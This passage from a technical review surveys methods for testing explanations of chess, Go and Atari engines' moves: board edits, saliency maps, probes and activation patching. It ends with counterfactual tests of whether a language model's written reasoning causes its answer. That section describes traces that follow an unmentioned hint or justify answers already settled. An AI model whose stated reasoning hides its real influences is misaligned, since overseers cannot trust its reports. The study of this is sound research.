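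Schut and colleagues connect this pawn with a queen sacrifice in a line that AlphaZero's search examined. After 9.Bg5 h6 10.Be3, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen recaptures there. Black moves a knight to g4, which uncovers an attack on the queen. White ignores the attack and takes the knight with 13.hxg4. White ends up with a knight and a bishop for the queen, but is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king less sheltered. If White plays 9.Be3 at once and the same moves follow, the final position is identical except that the pawn is on h7, and White is lost.

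Moving the pawn from h6 back to h7 is an unusually clean edit because it keeps the material the same, and both positions can arise in a real game. The verdict changes, which confirms the claim about the game that the sacrifice works only with the pawn on h6.

It doesn't show that AlphaZero played 9.Bg5 because of the sacrifice. In AlphaZero's main line, Black first exchanges knights on f3 (9...Nxf3+ 10.Qxf3 h6 11.Be3), and the sacrifice never arises. Even in the side line, White could recapture on d4 with the bishop, as AlphaZero does in its own analysis of 9.Be3. The grandmaster who studied the position gave two other benefits of provoking the pawn: it makes Black's advance ...f5 less effective, and it gives White's g-pawn a target. Any of these benefits might have been reason enough to play 9.Bg5.

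To test whether the sacrifice led AlphaZero to prefer 9.Bg5, the experimenter would have to rerun the decision on edited versions of the position before move 9. In these versions, the sacrifice should no longer work, but the pawn should still come to h6 and still have its other drawbacks there. If AlphaZero's policy then favours 9.Bg5 over 9.Be3 by less, and control edits of similar size have no such effect, the sacrifice probably contributed to the preference. The most obvious edit, putting the pawn on h6 from the start so that there is nothing left to provoke, fails because the pawn could then capture a bishop that lands on g5. AlphaZero would avoid 9.Bg5 for that reason alone.

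A neater way to test the move AlphaZero chooses after searching is to forbid 13.hxg4 in that line of the search tree, without changing the position. The experimenter could then see whether the search still selects 9.Bg5.

### Scoring every piece

Even without a stated reason to test, a tester can remove each piece in turn, measure the effect and shade the board accordingly to produce a saliency map. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) designed a version called SARFA that aims to identify the pieces behind a particular move.

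SARFA first converts the values of all legal moves into shares that add up to 1:

share of a move = exp(Q of that move) / sum of exp(Q) over all moves

It then removes a piece and calculates Δp, the drop in the chosen move's share. It also calculates D, a measure of how much the removal reshuffles the shares of the other moves among themselves (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and turns it into K = 1 / (1 + D). The piece's score is

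2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp)

which is high only if both K and Δp are high. With Δp = 0.4, the score is 0.57 if the other moves keep their relative values (D = 0), and 0.31 if D = 3.

In one position, Stockfish plays Bb6, which traps a rook and a queen. The move works because White's knight on a4 protects the bishop. Removing the knight therefore weakens Bb6 in particular, so the knight gets a high score. Removing White's queen makes every move worse by about the same amount, so Δp is small. Removing Black's pawn on c6 improves another move, Bb4, which raises D and lowers the pawn's score.

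That last discount is debatable. If Bb4 is a poor move only because of the pawn on c6, then the pawn is part of the reason Stockfish played Bb6 and not Bb4. SARFA treats the pawn as irrelevant because it plays no part in how Bb6 works. This is a sensible rule for teaching chess, but it can hide a real cause of Stockfish's choice.

Puri and colleagues gave fifteen puzzles to forty players rated 1600 to 2000. The players solved 72.41% of them with SARFA's maps and 56.67% with no map. With maps from two earlier methods they solved 40.84% and 24.60%, so a bad map can be worse than none. In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's scores separated these from the other pieces with an AUC of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. As a control, Puri and colleagues removed a random piece that the experts considered irrelevant, and the AUC stayed at 0.92.

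Both tests mainly concern the game, because a map that marks the pieces in the solution helps people solve the puzzle whatever made the engine choose the move. The evidence about the cause comes from the scores, which are based on how Stockfish responds to the edits.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) explains an engine's evaluation of a position, not its choice of move. SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs. Here the inputs are all the pieces except the kings, and the output is White's chance of winning according to Stockfish. The pieces can be added one at a time, in any order, to a board with only the kings, where White's chance is 50%. A piece's score is the average change in that chance when it is added, over all possible orders. In a position where two white rooks face a black queen and the engine gives White 50%, each rook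 scores +28 percentage points and the queen −56.

Spinnato supports the method with worked examples but no systematic test. In one, a white rook with open lines scores 56 points for White, while a black rook stuck among pawns scores 32 for Black. The white rook should score higher, but the sizes of the scores are harder to interpret. Many of the boards averaged to produce them lack some of those pawns, so part of the black rook's score comes from positions where it has much more freedom.

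Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, used chess to test explanation methods. They collected 30 million positions from online games, divided about equally between check, checkmate and neither, and trained a network to tell the three classes apart. It was 99.02% accurate on new positions. For checkmate, the rules determine which pieces are essential, because removing an essential piece means the position is no longer checkmate. Mücke and Pfahler compared several methods' scores with these known answers.

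In one checkmate, four of the methods clearly highlighted the king and the attacking queen but gave little weight to two pawns, one blocking the king and the other guarding an escape square. Removing either pawn would let the king escape. Mücke and Pfahler suggest that the methods may detect a queen close to the king but miss the subtler rules.

Alternatively, the network itself may have ignored the pawns, in which case the maps were faithful to it. The answer key is about chess and can't settle this, but another of Mücke and Pfahler's results helps. Methods that blank out the input one part at a time matched the key almost perfectly on checkmates, with an average correlation distance of 0.05 (0 is full agreement and 1 is none). The four methods in the example, which all use the network's gradients, averaged between 0.28 and 0.53. Blanking out a piece shows how the network responds to its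 absence, so the network probably did depend on most of the essential pieces, and the gradient methods missed some of them. However, the ranking depends on the distance measure. One of the gradient methods came closest to the key by Euclidean distance, which is also sensitive to the scale of the scores.

### Testing the stories people tell about saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of the input a program is sensitive to, and people then supply the reason. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about programs that play Atari video games. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the program's behaviour, but only 3 came with more direct experimental evidence.

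Atrey and colleagues then ran such experiments in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball destroy the top rows from behind. The map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which fits the popular explanation that the program aims at tunnels. If that explanation were right, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. This is good evidence that the map depended on location, but weaker evidence about whether the program aims at tunnels, because they measured the highlight and not where the program sent the ball.

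The second experiment did measure behaviour. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps nearly always highlighted the score display. Atrey and colleagues froze the display, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The program did worse to varying degrees, and often died early, so it was using the display in some way. But the maps looked much the same in every version and gave little indication of how much worse the program would do.

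In the third example, also in Amidar, enemies seemed to be more salient when they were close to the player. But their recorded distances showed no consistent relationship with saliency, and moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on it, so the observer had seen a pattern that wasn't there.

### Letting a model find the edit

In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) worked backwards from a different action. They trained a network to draw the game screen with the smallest change that would make the program take that action. The user sees the original screen, the altered one and the difference between them.

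The researchers tested whether this helped by training two programs to play Space Invaders about equally well, one of which couldn't see its own ship. Thirty people without machine learning expertise tried to tell which program had the fault. After watching videos, 57% chose correctly. After seeing 20 explanations, 90% did, and 60% could also name the fault, which none had managed before. Another thirty people saw real screens from similar moments instead of the drawn ones. Their success rate fell from 63% to 47%, which could be due to chance. The real screens often differed from the original in so many ways that people couldn't tell which difference mattered.

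In a follow-up study, *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), a group that included Olson, fed the altered screens back to the programs. With the original method, the programs took the intended action only 17% to 28% of the time, with 18% and 17% for the two Space Invaders programs. So people had found the fault with the help of "counterfactuals" that mostly didn't change the decision as intended. Huber and colleagues think the method still helped people because it left alone whatever the program couldn't see, so the ship never moved in the faulty program's pictures.

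Their own method produced the intended action 46% to 70% of the time. People who used it to identify the goals of three Pac-Man programs scored 1.65 out of 3, compared with 1.18 with the older method and 0.8 with no counterfactuals. They were no better at choosing which program to use for a given goal. A counterfactual can be useful without being correct, but checking it takes only one run of the program, so there is little excuse for skipping the check.

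### Strange and illegal positions

Programs learn from positions that occur in play, and an edited position may be unlike any of them. If the program then behaves oddly, the cause may be the unfamiliar board rather than the missing reason. Some edits, such as removing a king, also break the rules. SARFA never removes a king. If an edited position is illegal, Spinnato's method gives the move to the other side and, if that doesn't help, scores the position as a draw. Both of Spinnato's fixes let the calculation continue, but with numbers that have little to do with the piece in question.

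Even an edit that looks neutral can change which moves are allowed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a test that reflects chess positions from left to right. Reflection puts a king from the e-file on the d-file, where it can't castle. In 349 of the 500 test pairs, the reflected position lost castling rights, so the two positions were only approximately equivalent.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, use Stockfish to generate positions instead of editing them by hand. Stockfish continues the game in several ways after its best move and after a weaker one. A good explanation of the best move should name a feature that is present in the first set of positions and absent from the second. They also build controls, called nearby negatives, which start along a good continuation until the side that is ahead plays a weaker move and loses the advantage.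 In one case, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two sets but was also true of a nearby negative, so it had little to do with the advantage.

For each of 100 positions, a language model proposed features from eight examples, and Press and Golubev tested them on 24 new positions. They scored each feature by its lowest accuracy across the good positions, the bad positions and the nearby negatives. Eight language models averaged between 3% and 17% when asked directly. When the models first collected features that were more common in winning positions, their averages rose to between 17% and 30%. Every test position can arise in play, so the method avoids the problem of strange boards. But it tests only the claim about the game, and Press and Golubev say it doesn't measure the engine's internal reasoning.

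### Edits that change several things

Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" when it is meant to change one thing but unintentionally alters others, as taking the knight off d7 does. They recommend editing the state of the game (the position of a brick, say) instead of blurring pixels, so that the game redraws a consistent screen. But moving a brick can still affect more than the experimenter intended.

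A stronger engine can help check that nothing else has changed. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added one or two pointless stones to Go positions, mostly in territory that was already settled. They accepted an edit only if an engine running 800 simulations gave nearly the same chance of winning before and after. Because that engine's search might also miss something on the edited board, they made it include the move that had been best on the original board.

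Adding two such stones could make KataGo with 50 simulations play a losing move in 58% of the games tested. In one position, KataGo had correctly planned to capture a large white group by playing at E1. After the edit, it saved four of its own stones instead. Its choice of E1 had depended on two distant points being empty, but nobody would call that the reason for the move. A changed move shows that the edit affected the decision, but not necessarily by removing the stated reason. It helps to remove that reason in several ways, such as putting the knight on b6, pinning it, or blocking the e-file so that the rook no longer covers e5. If the model favors the rook move less each time, an accidental side effect is a less likely explanation.

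### Two reasons that hide each other

Suppose the program chooses the rook move both because it stops the knight and because it takes an open file, and either reason would have been enough. The program still plays the move with the knight on b6, because of the file, and with the file closed, because of the knight. Each test on its own suggests that the reason being tested made no difference.

Spinnato's position with the two rooks contains a numerical example, if one leaves out the black queen:

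| White has | White's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Only the rook on e3 | 98.0% |
| Only the rook on e4 | 98.3% |
| Neither rook | 50% |

White loses less than 2 percentage points if one rook is removed, but nearly 50 if both are. A method that removes pieces one at a time would therefore rate both rooks as almost worthless. Puri and colleagues name this as a limitation of SARFA, which tests each piece separately, and suggest removing several at once. SHAP evaluates every combination and gives each rook about 25 points.

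The remedy takes a lot of computation, because 30 pieces have more than a billion combinations. Spinnato samples at most 10,000 of them per position and gives Stockfish a tenth of a second for each. The remedy also makes the problem of strange boards worse, since most combinations are very unlike the positions that occur in a game.

A tester with a specific explanation needs far fewer positions. Testing two reasons takes only four: the original, one without each reason and one without both. But the tester has to know the rival reasons. For 9.Bg5 there are already three, and AlphaZero may have had others that nobody has put into words. If AlphaZero still played the move with the sacrifice ruled out, the sacrifice might have been irrelevant, or another reason might have been enough without it.

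## Looking inside the network for the stated reason

Editing the board tests a reason from outside the network, and the edit often changes more than the reason. A tester who can see the network's internal activity can leave the board alone and look for the reason there. This activity is the set of numbers the network computes between taking in the position and producing a policy. It computes them in layers, each working from the output of the one before.

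If a network moved its rook to e1 to stop the knight reaching e5, some of the numbers it computed should depend on whether the knight can reach e5, and its preference for the rook move should depend on those numbers.

### Present, used, and able to move the choice

A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information from the network's activity. A researcher records the activity h at one layer for thousands of chess positions and labels each position by whether a knight can reach e5. The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high when a knight can reach e5 and low when none can. If the probe also works on new positions, that layer contains the information.

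Even if a probe finds the stated reason in the network, the network may not use it to choose the move. Suppose that one number, *a*, tracks whether the knight can reach e5, another number, *f*, tracks whether the e-file is open, and the network scores the rook move as 2*f* + 0*a*. A probe would read *a* perfectly, but changing *a* would not change the rook move's score. Unused information is probably common, because the input already describes the whole board, and a layer may carry facts that matter only for other moves.

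To find out whether the network uses the information, the researcher has to change the network's activity. The researcher can do this with activation patching or with ablation, which removes part of the activity, usually by setting it to zero. If this makes the rook move much less probable, but disturbing other parts in the same way lowers its probability only a little, the network was relying on the part that the researcher replaced or removed.

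In amplification, the researcher instead increases the network's activity along the direction that represents "the knight can reach e5" and checks whether the network favours the rook move more. If it does, this is the strongest evidence that the direction represents what the researcher thinks it does, because damage to the network can lower a move's probability in many ways but will rarely raise the probability of the predicted move. Removal is the better test of a single past decision, though, because amplification shows only that a reason could change the choice, not that it influenced the choice at the time.

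### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to test whether a network that had learned chess without human games represented human chess concepts. They took some concepts, such as king safety, mobility and threats, from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, and programmed another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and many features of pawn structure.

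The main body of AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each outputs 16,384 numbers. McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer, and repeated this for saved copies of the network from a training run of a million steps. For concepts with a numerical score, the probe learned from 100,000 positions from human games, and the test used 30,000 others. With z for the activity, c for the true value of the concept and N for the number of positions, the fit minimised

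(1/N) · Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ · (Σ|w| + |b|)

The first part is the average squared error. The second penalises large weights, so most of them end up at zero and the probe has to rely on a few of the 16,384 numbers. The penalty matters because a more powerful probe could compute the concept from the positions of the pieces even if AlphaZero didn't, so its success would reveal little about AlphaZero. As controls, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board, to see what the network had added, and on random targets, to check that a probe couldn't fit just any target.

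Many concepts became easier to read from about 32,000 training steps, when AlphaZero's opening play was also changing quickly. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score poorly before 16,000 steps, but from 64,000 steps on, a probe at layer 10 accounted for more than 75% of the variation in that score. Opponent threats of mate in one became easier to detect from layer to layer throughout the network. McGrath and colleagues take this as a sign that the network looks at least one move ahead without any search.

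Probes for threats in general and for material imbalance did best at an early layer of the trained AlphaZero network and much worse at later layers. The network may have used this information and then dropped it, or rewritten it in a form that a simple probe can't detect. A researcher who probed only the last layer might wrongly conclude that AlphaZero doesn't use information about threats. Probes for a few concepts, mostly about pawns, did badly at every layer.

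McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's score was furthest off. In 12 of these, the probe's score was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave such captures to its search, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to account for them. The probe therefore measured something close to Stockfish's score but not identical to it.

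All of this evidence is correlational, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. They also predicted AlphaZero's value from sets of human concepts, and found that material dominated early in training while king safety and mobility became important later. But a concept can predict the value without contributing to it, and a probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. In the rook example, a probe for "the knight can reach e5" might be detecting the absence of a white pawn that guards e5. So if someone explains an AlphaZero move by king safety, these results show that the explanation is possible, because the network represents something like king safety, but they don't confirm it for any move.

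### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used interventions to study Leela's policy network without its search. In one position, White plays a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. A commentator would say White moved the knight to set up the mate. If the network chose the knight move without search, that explanation can be true only if a representation of the rook move inside the network influenced the choice.

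This version of Leela is a transformer network that keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each of its 15 layers has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. Each head has a 64-by-64 grid of weights that sets how much information each square receives from every other. The network computes a move's final score only from the numbers on the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares where those moves start and end.

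The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. They numbered the player's first move 1, the reply 2 and the player's next move 3. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%, since rules of thumb might then be enough to solve it. To ensure there was one clear line, they also required Leela to give each of the player's moves at least 50%, and the small network to give the reply at least 50%. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

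For each puzzle, the researchers slightly altered the position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose alterations that ruined the winning move according to Leela but hardly affected the small network, so that the difference would be subtle. They then ran Leela on the original position and, at one layer, replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered position. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)).

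In early layers, the square Jenner and colleagues had altered mattered most, and in late layers the landing square of move 1 did, neither of which is surprising. In the middle layers, however, the landing square of move 3 mattered a great deal. Replacing its numbers at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. In the example, the square that became important was h4, where the rook gives mate.

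One attention head, the 12th in layer 12 (L12H12), seemed to carry this information back to the square of move 1. The weight that links the two squares is one of about 1.5 million attention weights in the network. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together.

Other heads had weights that followed the moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues counted 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They blocked information from leaving the landing square of move 3 through the heads for the piece that moves there. In the example, this would stop the rook heads from passing on what a rook on h4 attacks. In longer puzzles, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

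Finally, they trained a probe to find the landing square of move 3. Given the landing square of move 1, it scores every square y by

h(y) · UᵀV · h(square of move 1) + c

and turns the scores into probabilities. U, V and c come from training, and h is the activity on a square. The probe picked the right square 92% of the time after layer 12, against 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. That figure applies only to difficult puzzles with one forced line that Leela solves, and there is no reason to expect it in an ordinary middlegame.

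The selection of puzzles affected the other results too. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, moves 1 and 2 land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. When the two moves land on different squares, most of the effects are much weaker, and the single weight in L12H12 matters less than the other 4,095 together. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. The weight had a large effect in only a minority of puzzles, so an explanation of one move needs to be tested on that position.

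### Follow-ups on Leela

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the player's later moves, numbers 5 and 7. Patching the square of move 5 affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle, and probes could read move 7 a little better than in a random network. Head L12H12 was important when the opponent captured on the square of move 1 and move 3 went elsewhere, but no single head mattered much when all three moves landed on different squares.

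Cruz also tested 609 positions with two good lines, where Leela gave each line about half the probability. Disturbing the square of move 3 in one line often made Leela favour the other. This suggests that the network compares lines, which Jenner and colleagues hadn't tested.

The opponent's replies illustrate the difference between a network containing information and using it. Probes could read the replies, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect when the reply landed on a square of its own. Cruz leaves open whether the network is planning or has learned sophisticated patterns. This distinction matters less for the explanation "it played the knight move because the rook then mates", because a representation of the rook move helped to produce the choice in either case.

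A more serious limit is that look-ahead can be working inside the network while something else decides the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* took the activity from intermediate layers of Leela's policy network and fed it straight to the output stage, which gives a policy for each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. When the study repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these "forgotten" puzzles, it found nearly the same signs of look-ahead. Probes could read move 3 with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the right move had only 5.8% of the final policy, and cutting the single weight in L12H12 lowered that to 1.0%.

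The winning moves that Leela forgot were usually sacrifices, and in 68.3% of cases it preferred a quiet move. To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, the study pushed the activity at layer 13 in a direction that made the policy less sensitive to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly failed. Pushes in random directions helped much less, so this is good evidence that a preference for safety led Leela to reject the winning moves. But the study used Stockfish's measures of safety as stand-ins for whatever Leela represents, and it doesn't show how the network implements the preference.

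In many forgotten puzzles, Leela's policy network finds a mate but chooses another move, so it would be wrong to say that it overlooked the mate. It can also be a mistake to attribute a move to look-ahead, since finding look-ahead inside the network doesn't establish that it produced the move.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined one such failure in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. A newer Leela network gave a probability of 28.8% to a queen capture on h7 that mates at once, and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They split the network's activity into "features", components each active in only a few situations, and suppressed them to see how the moves' probabilities changed. Some features represented the support that a bishop on d3 gives the queen, and others represented the protection from an enemy rook. They attribute the mating move's low probability to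 the network giving too much weight to defensive duties connected with the pawn on g2.

This comes close to a checked explanation of a single surprising decision, but the labels can be inaccurate. Lin and colleagues tested their labels against rules written in code, and the simple ones did very well. But the feature labelled as a mating threat by the opponent's queen matched its rule in only 67% of the cases where it was active, and it was active in only 10% of the cases that fitted the rule. An explanation built from such labels only roughly describes what the network computes.

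### Concepts from rejected lines

Probes and labels start from human concepts, which may not include the real reason for a surprising move. Schut and colleagues, whose study also supplied the 9.Bg5 example, started from AlphaZero's own decisions. They took a line that AlphaZero's search preferred and one that it rejected, and recorded the network's activity at each step t, z⁺ for the preferred line and z⁻ for the rejected one. They then looked for the sparsest vector v such that

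v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step t

As written, v = 0 satisfies this inequality, so a working version must also rule that out. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can separate one pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues added rejected lines that branch off at later moves.

The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They kept a vector only if a weaker network could learn from positions that exemplify the vector's concept, and then choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the vectors. They then checked whether each remaining vector's concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which removed another 27.1% of those that remained.

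The method assumes that AlphaZero preferred the line because of some concept and that a single direction in the activity captures it. Since the vector separates preferred from rejected lines by construction, the separation is no evidence for the assumption. To test whether such vectors influence the policy, Schut and colleagues amplified them:

z̃ = (1 − α) · z + α · β · (‖z‖ / ‖v‖) · v

Here z is the original activity, z̃ is the new activity, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The fraction gives v the same length as z, β scales it down, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the mixture moves from the original. The best β was 0.01. With α = 0.5, the new activity is half of the original plus a vector in the direction of v that is one hundredth as long as that half.

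Schut and colleagues tried this on the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles with 100 positions for each strategic theme. Amplifying a theme's vector could make AlphaZero's policy choose a correct move more often than the unmodified network. They plot the gain but don't state its size. At α = 0.5, the formula mostly shrinks the activity, so the best control would be to shrink it equally and push in a random direction. However, vectors that had been better at recognising their theme in new positions also produced larger gains, which shrinking alone wouldn't explain.

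People had already named the puzzles' themes. Schut and colleagues tested the concepts they discovered in AlphaZero differently, by checking whether another network (and later four grandmasters) could learn from examples of them. Successful learning shows that the examples have something useful in common, but not that the concept made AlphaZero prefer 9.Bg5 to 9.Be3. A direct test would be to subtract the concept's vector from the network's activity before move 9 and compare the drop in the policy's probability for 9.Bg5 with the drop from subtracting a random vector.

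### A head that seemed to detect forks

Even when an ablation finds a real cause, the researcher can misname it. A small example comes from Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players at a chosen rating and plays directly from its policy. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) builds on an earlier analysis of a Maia-3 attention head that seemed at first to detect knight forks. In 100 positions where a knight could attack king and queen at once, removing the head lowered the raw score of the forking move by 2.78 on average. Removing any other head in the same layer changed the score by no more than 0.14.

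"Maia-3 played the fork because this head detected it" would have been a reasonable conclusion. But when a pawn made the same kind of fork, removing the head changed the score by only 0.10. Litman then tried other knight moves and found that the head affected those as well:

| Knight move | Change in score when the head is removed |
|---|---|
| Good, attacks something | −0.67 |
| Good, quiet | −0.30 |
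| Bad, attacks something | +0.27 |
| Bad, quiet | +0.78 |

The head raises the scores of good knight moves and lowers those of bad ones, especially pointless quiet moves. This is partly because Litman sorted moves into good and bad by the network's own ranking, and any influential head will tend to push moves towards their final rank. But that doesn't explain why the head lowers the scores of bad quiet moves nearly three times as much as those of bad attacks. The original ablation was sound, since the head did contribute to the forks, but the head's label was wrong, which only became clear from a fork by a different piece.

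The same check would be worthwhile for the features in *Chessformer* (2026), which describes Maia-3's design and reports that many learned features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins. Researchers usually label such features from the positions that activate them most strongly, and for a feature that represents good knight moves, those positions could easily be knight forks.

A label may also be correct only under some conditions. Litman raised Maia-3's rating setting from 700 to 2500 without changing its weights. In this eight-layer network, the average depth of the heads that influenced the move increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by other pieces. Maia-3 can therefore play the same fork at two settings for somewhat different internal reasons.

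### When interventions mislead

Removing one part of a network may have little effect because another part does the same job, as with the two white rooks in Spinnato's position. Cruz acknowledges that patching can miss effects spread over several components. Probes could read the opponent's replies but patching couldn't show that they mattered, so the network might not use them, or it might use them by several routes. Blocking all the routes at once is a better test. Jenner and colleagues found large effects in 60% of puzzles when they blocked a whole group of heads, and in little more than 10% when they cut a single weight, although the two sets of puzzles differed.

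Interventions can also create activity that no real position would produce. After patching, 63 squares carry numbers from one position and the last square from another, and the network may respond to this mismatch instead of the missing information. McGrath and colleagues warned that such changes might make later layers compute nonsense. The comparisons with other squares and other heads address this concern well on average, because equally artificial changes elsewhere had much less effect, but they are less convincing for a single position, where one unlucky mismatch could account for the result.

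### Which explanations this can settle

These methods work best on an explanation that names something specific and easy to locate, such as "The network played the knight to g6 because the rook then mates on h4." If disturbing h4 and blocking the rook heads both make the knight move much less likely, and similar changes elsewhere don't, the rook move was very probably part of the reason, though not necessarily all of it. The same tests can refute "the network overlooked the mate" by showing that the mate raised the probability of the right move but another preference outweighed it.

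Showing that a stated reason played no part is harder, because the information may be in a form the probe can't detect, or may affect the decision through parts of the network that the ablation left intact. Explanations that rest on a broad judgement, such as the long-term value of the shapes after move 37, mostly can't be checked this way yet, because nobody knows how to label positions for the probe or which activity to remove.

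When an engine searches before it moves, these tests explain only the policy and value that guided the search. With enough search, Leela finds the right moves in its forgotten puzzles. "Caution overrode the sacrifice" then correctly explains the move the network would have played without search, but the engine, after searching, plays the sacrifice.

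## Whether the reasoning a language model writes before a move decides it

The networks in the previous section produce only numbers. A language model usually writes a reasoning trace before its move, and the trace often resembles a search, with possible moves, the replies to them and a final choice. The trace is therefore an obvious candidate for the explanation of the move.

The trace could well influence the move. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each one from all the text before it. When it writes its move, its input therefore includes both the position and the trace. But the model might have played the same move without the trace, in which case the trace only justifies a choice that was already settled.

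Sometimes the order of the text is enough to rule out an explanation. In an abridged sample of QUEEN's output that Bhaskar and colleagues print, the model announces near the start that the best move is to promote a pawn, and only then goes through White's reply and Black's follow-up. Those later sentences can't have produced the announcement, because QUEEN hadn't written them yet. (Written analysis did shape QUEEN's training. The model analysed the positions after its candidate moves, merged the analyses into one explanation, and learned to write such explanations directly.)

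To find out whether the reasoning a model writes before a move affected that move, a tester has to run a counterfactual test. The tester cuts, alters or replaces part of the reasoning, gives it back as if the model had written it, and lets the model choose again. The share of moves that change over many positions measures how much that part mattered.

### Cutting, altering and replacing the text

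These tests go back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, who gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They intervened on its traces in four ways:

- They cut the trace off after each sentence and made the model answer at once.
- They put a mistake into one sentence and let the model carry on from there.
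- They had a language model reword the trace, in case the original phrasing carried hidden information.
- They replaced the trace with rows of dots, in case it helped only by giving the model more time to compute.

Rewording hardly affected accuracy and the dots didn't improve it, so any benefit from the trace seems to have come from its content. The effect of cutting varied widely between question sets. The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions. On seven of the eight sets, the model relied on its trace less than a smaller model did, probably because it could already predict more of the answers without the trace. A language model that plays chess well may likewise find the move before writing a trace, which would make the trace less likely to be the cause.

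Lanham and colleagues add that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful. A model might choose the rook move because of the knight before writing anything, and then truthfully write that the knight was the reason. Cutting the trace would not change the move, yet the explanation would be correct. The tests measure whether the text helped cause the answer, which is related to, but different from, whether the text describes the cause correctly.

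A trace can also cause an answer without mentioning the reason for it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a model questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" and selected traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied parts of these traces into a prompt without the hint. The more of a trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The text carried the hint's influence through many slightly biased steps, though a reader would have found no sign of the hint in it. The 2026 study *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* examined the related problem described in its title by inserting hints directly into the traces of three models.

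Recent models write much longer traces, and they often settle on an answer well before the end. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three models answer after every sentence of their reasoning about mathematics, logic and science. Typically, the model went from no clear answer to its final one within a single sentence. On average, this happened around the middle of the trace, but for a Gemma 4 model it happened after only 13% to 23% of it. In much of the text after that point, the model questioned or rechecked its answer without affecting it.

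Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in the traces of one model, gpt-oss-20b. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the decisive sentence, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they cut the trace at that sentence and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the answer stayed the same in 61%. The later text still had some effect, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs. They also left out traces that barely raised the model's confidence, so their results are little evidence of how often a trace matters.

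*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reversed the directions in a navigation model's written reasoning, changing left to right, and kept the rest plausible. The model's performance dropped sharply, about as much as it did with a cruder replacement. Because this edit reverses the conclusion, the result shows that the model follows its conclusion, but it doesn't show that the observations before it mattered.

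### Turning traces into search trees

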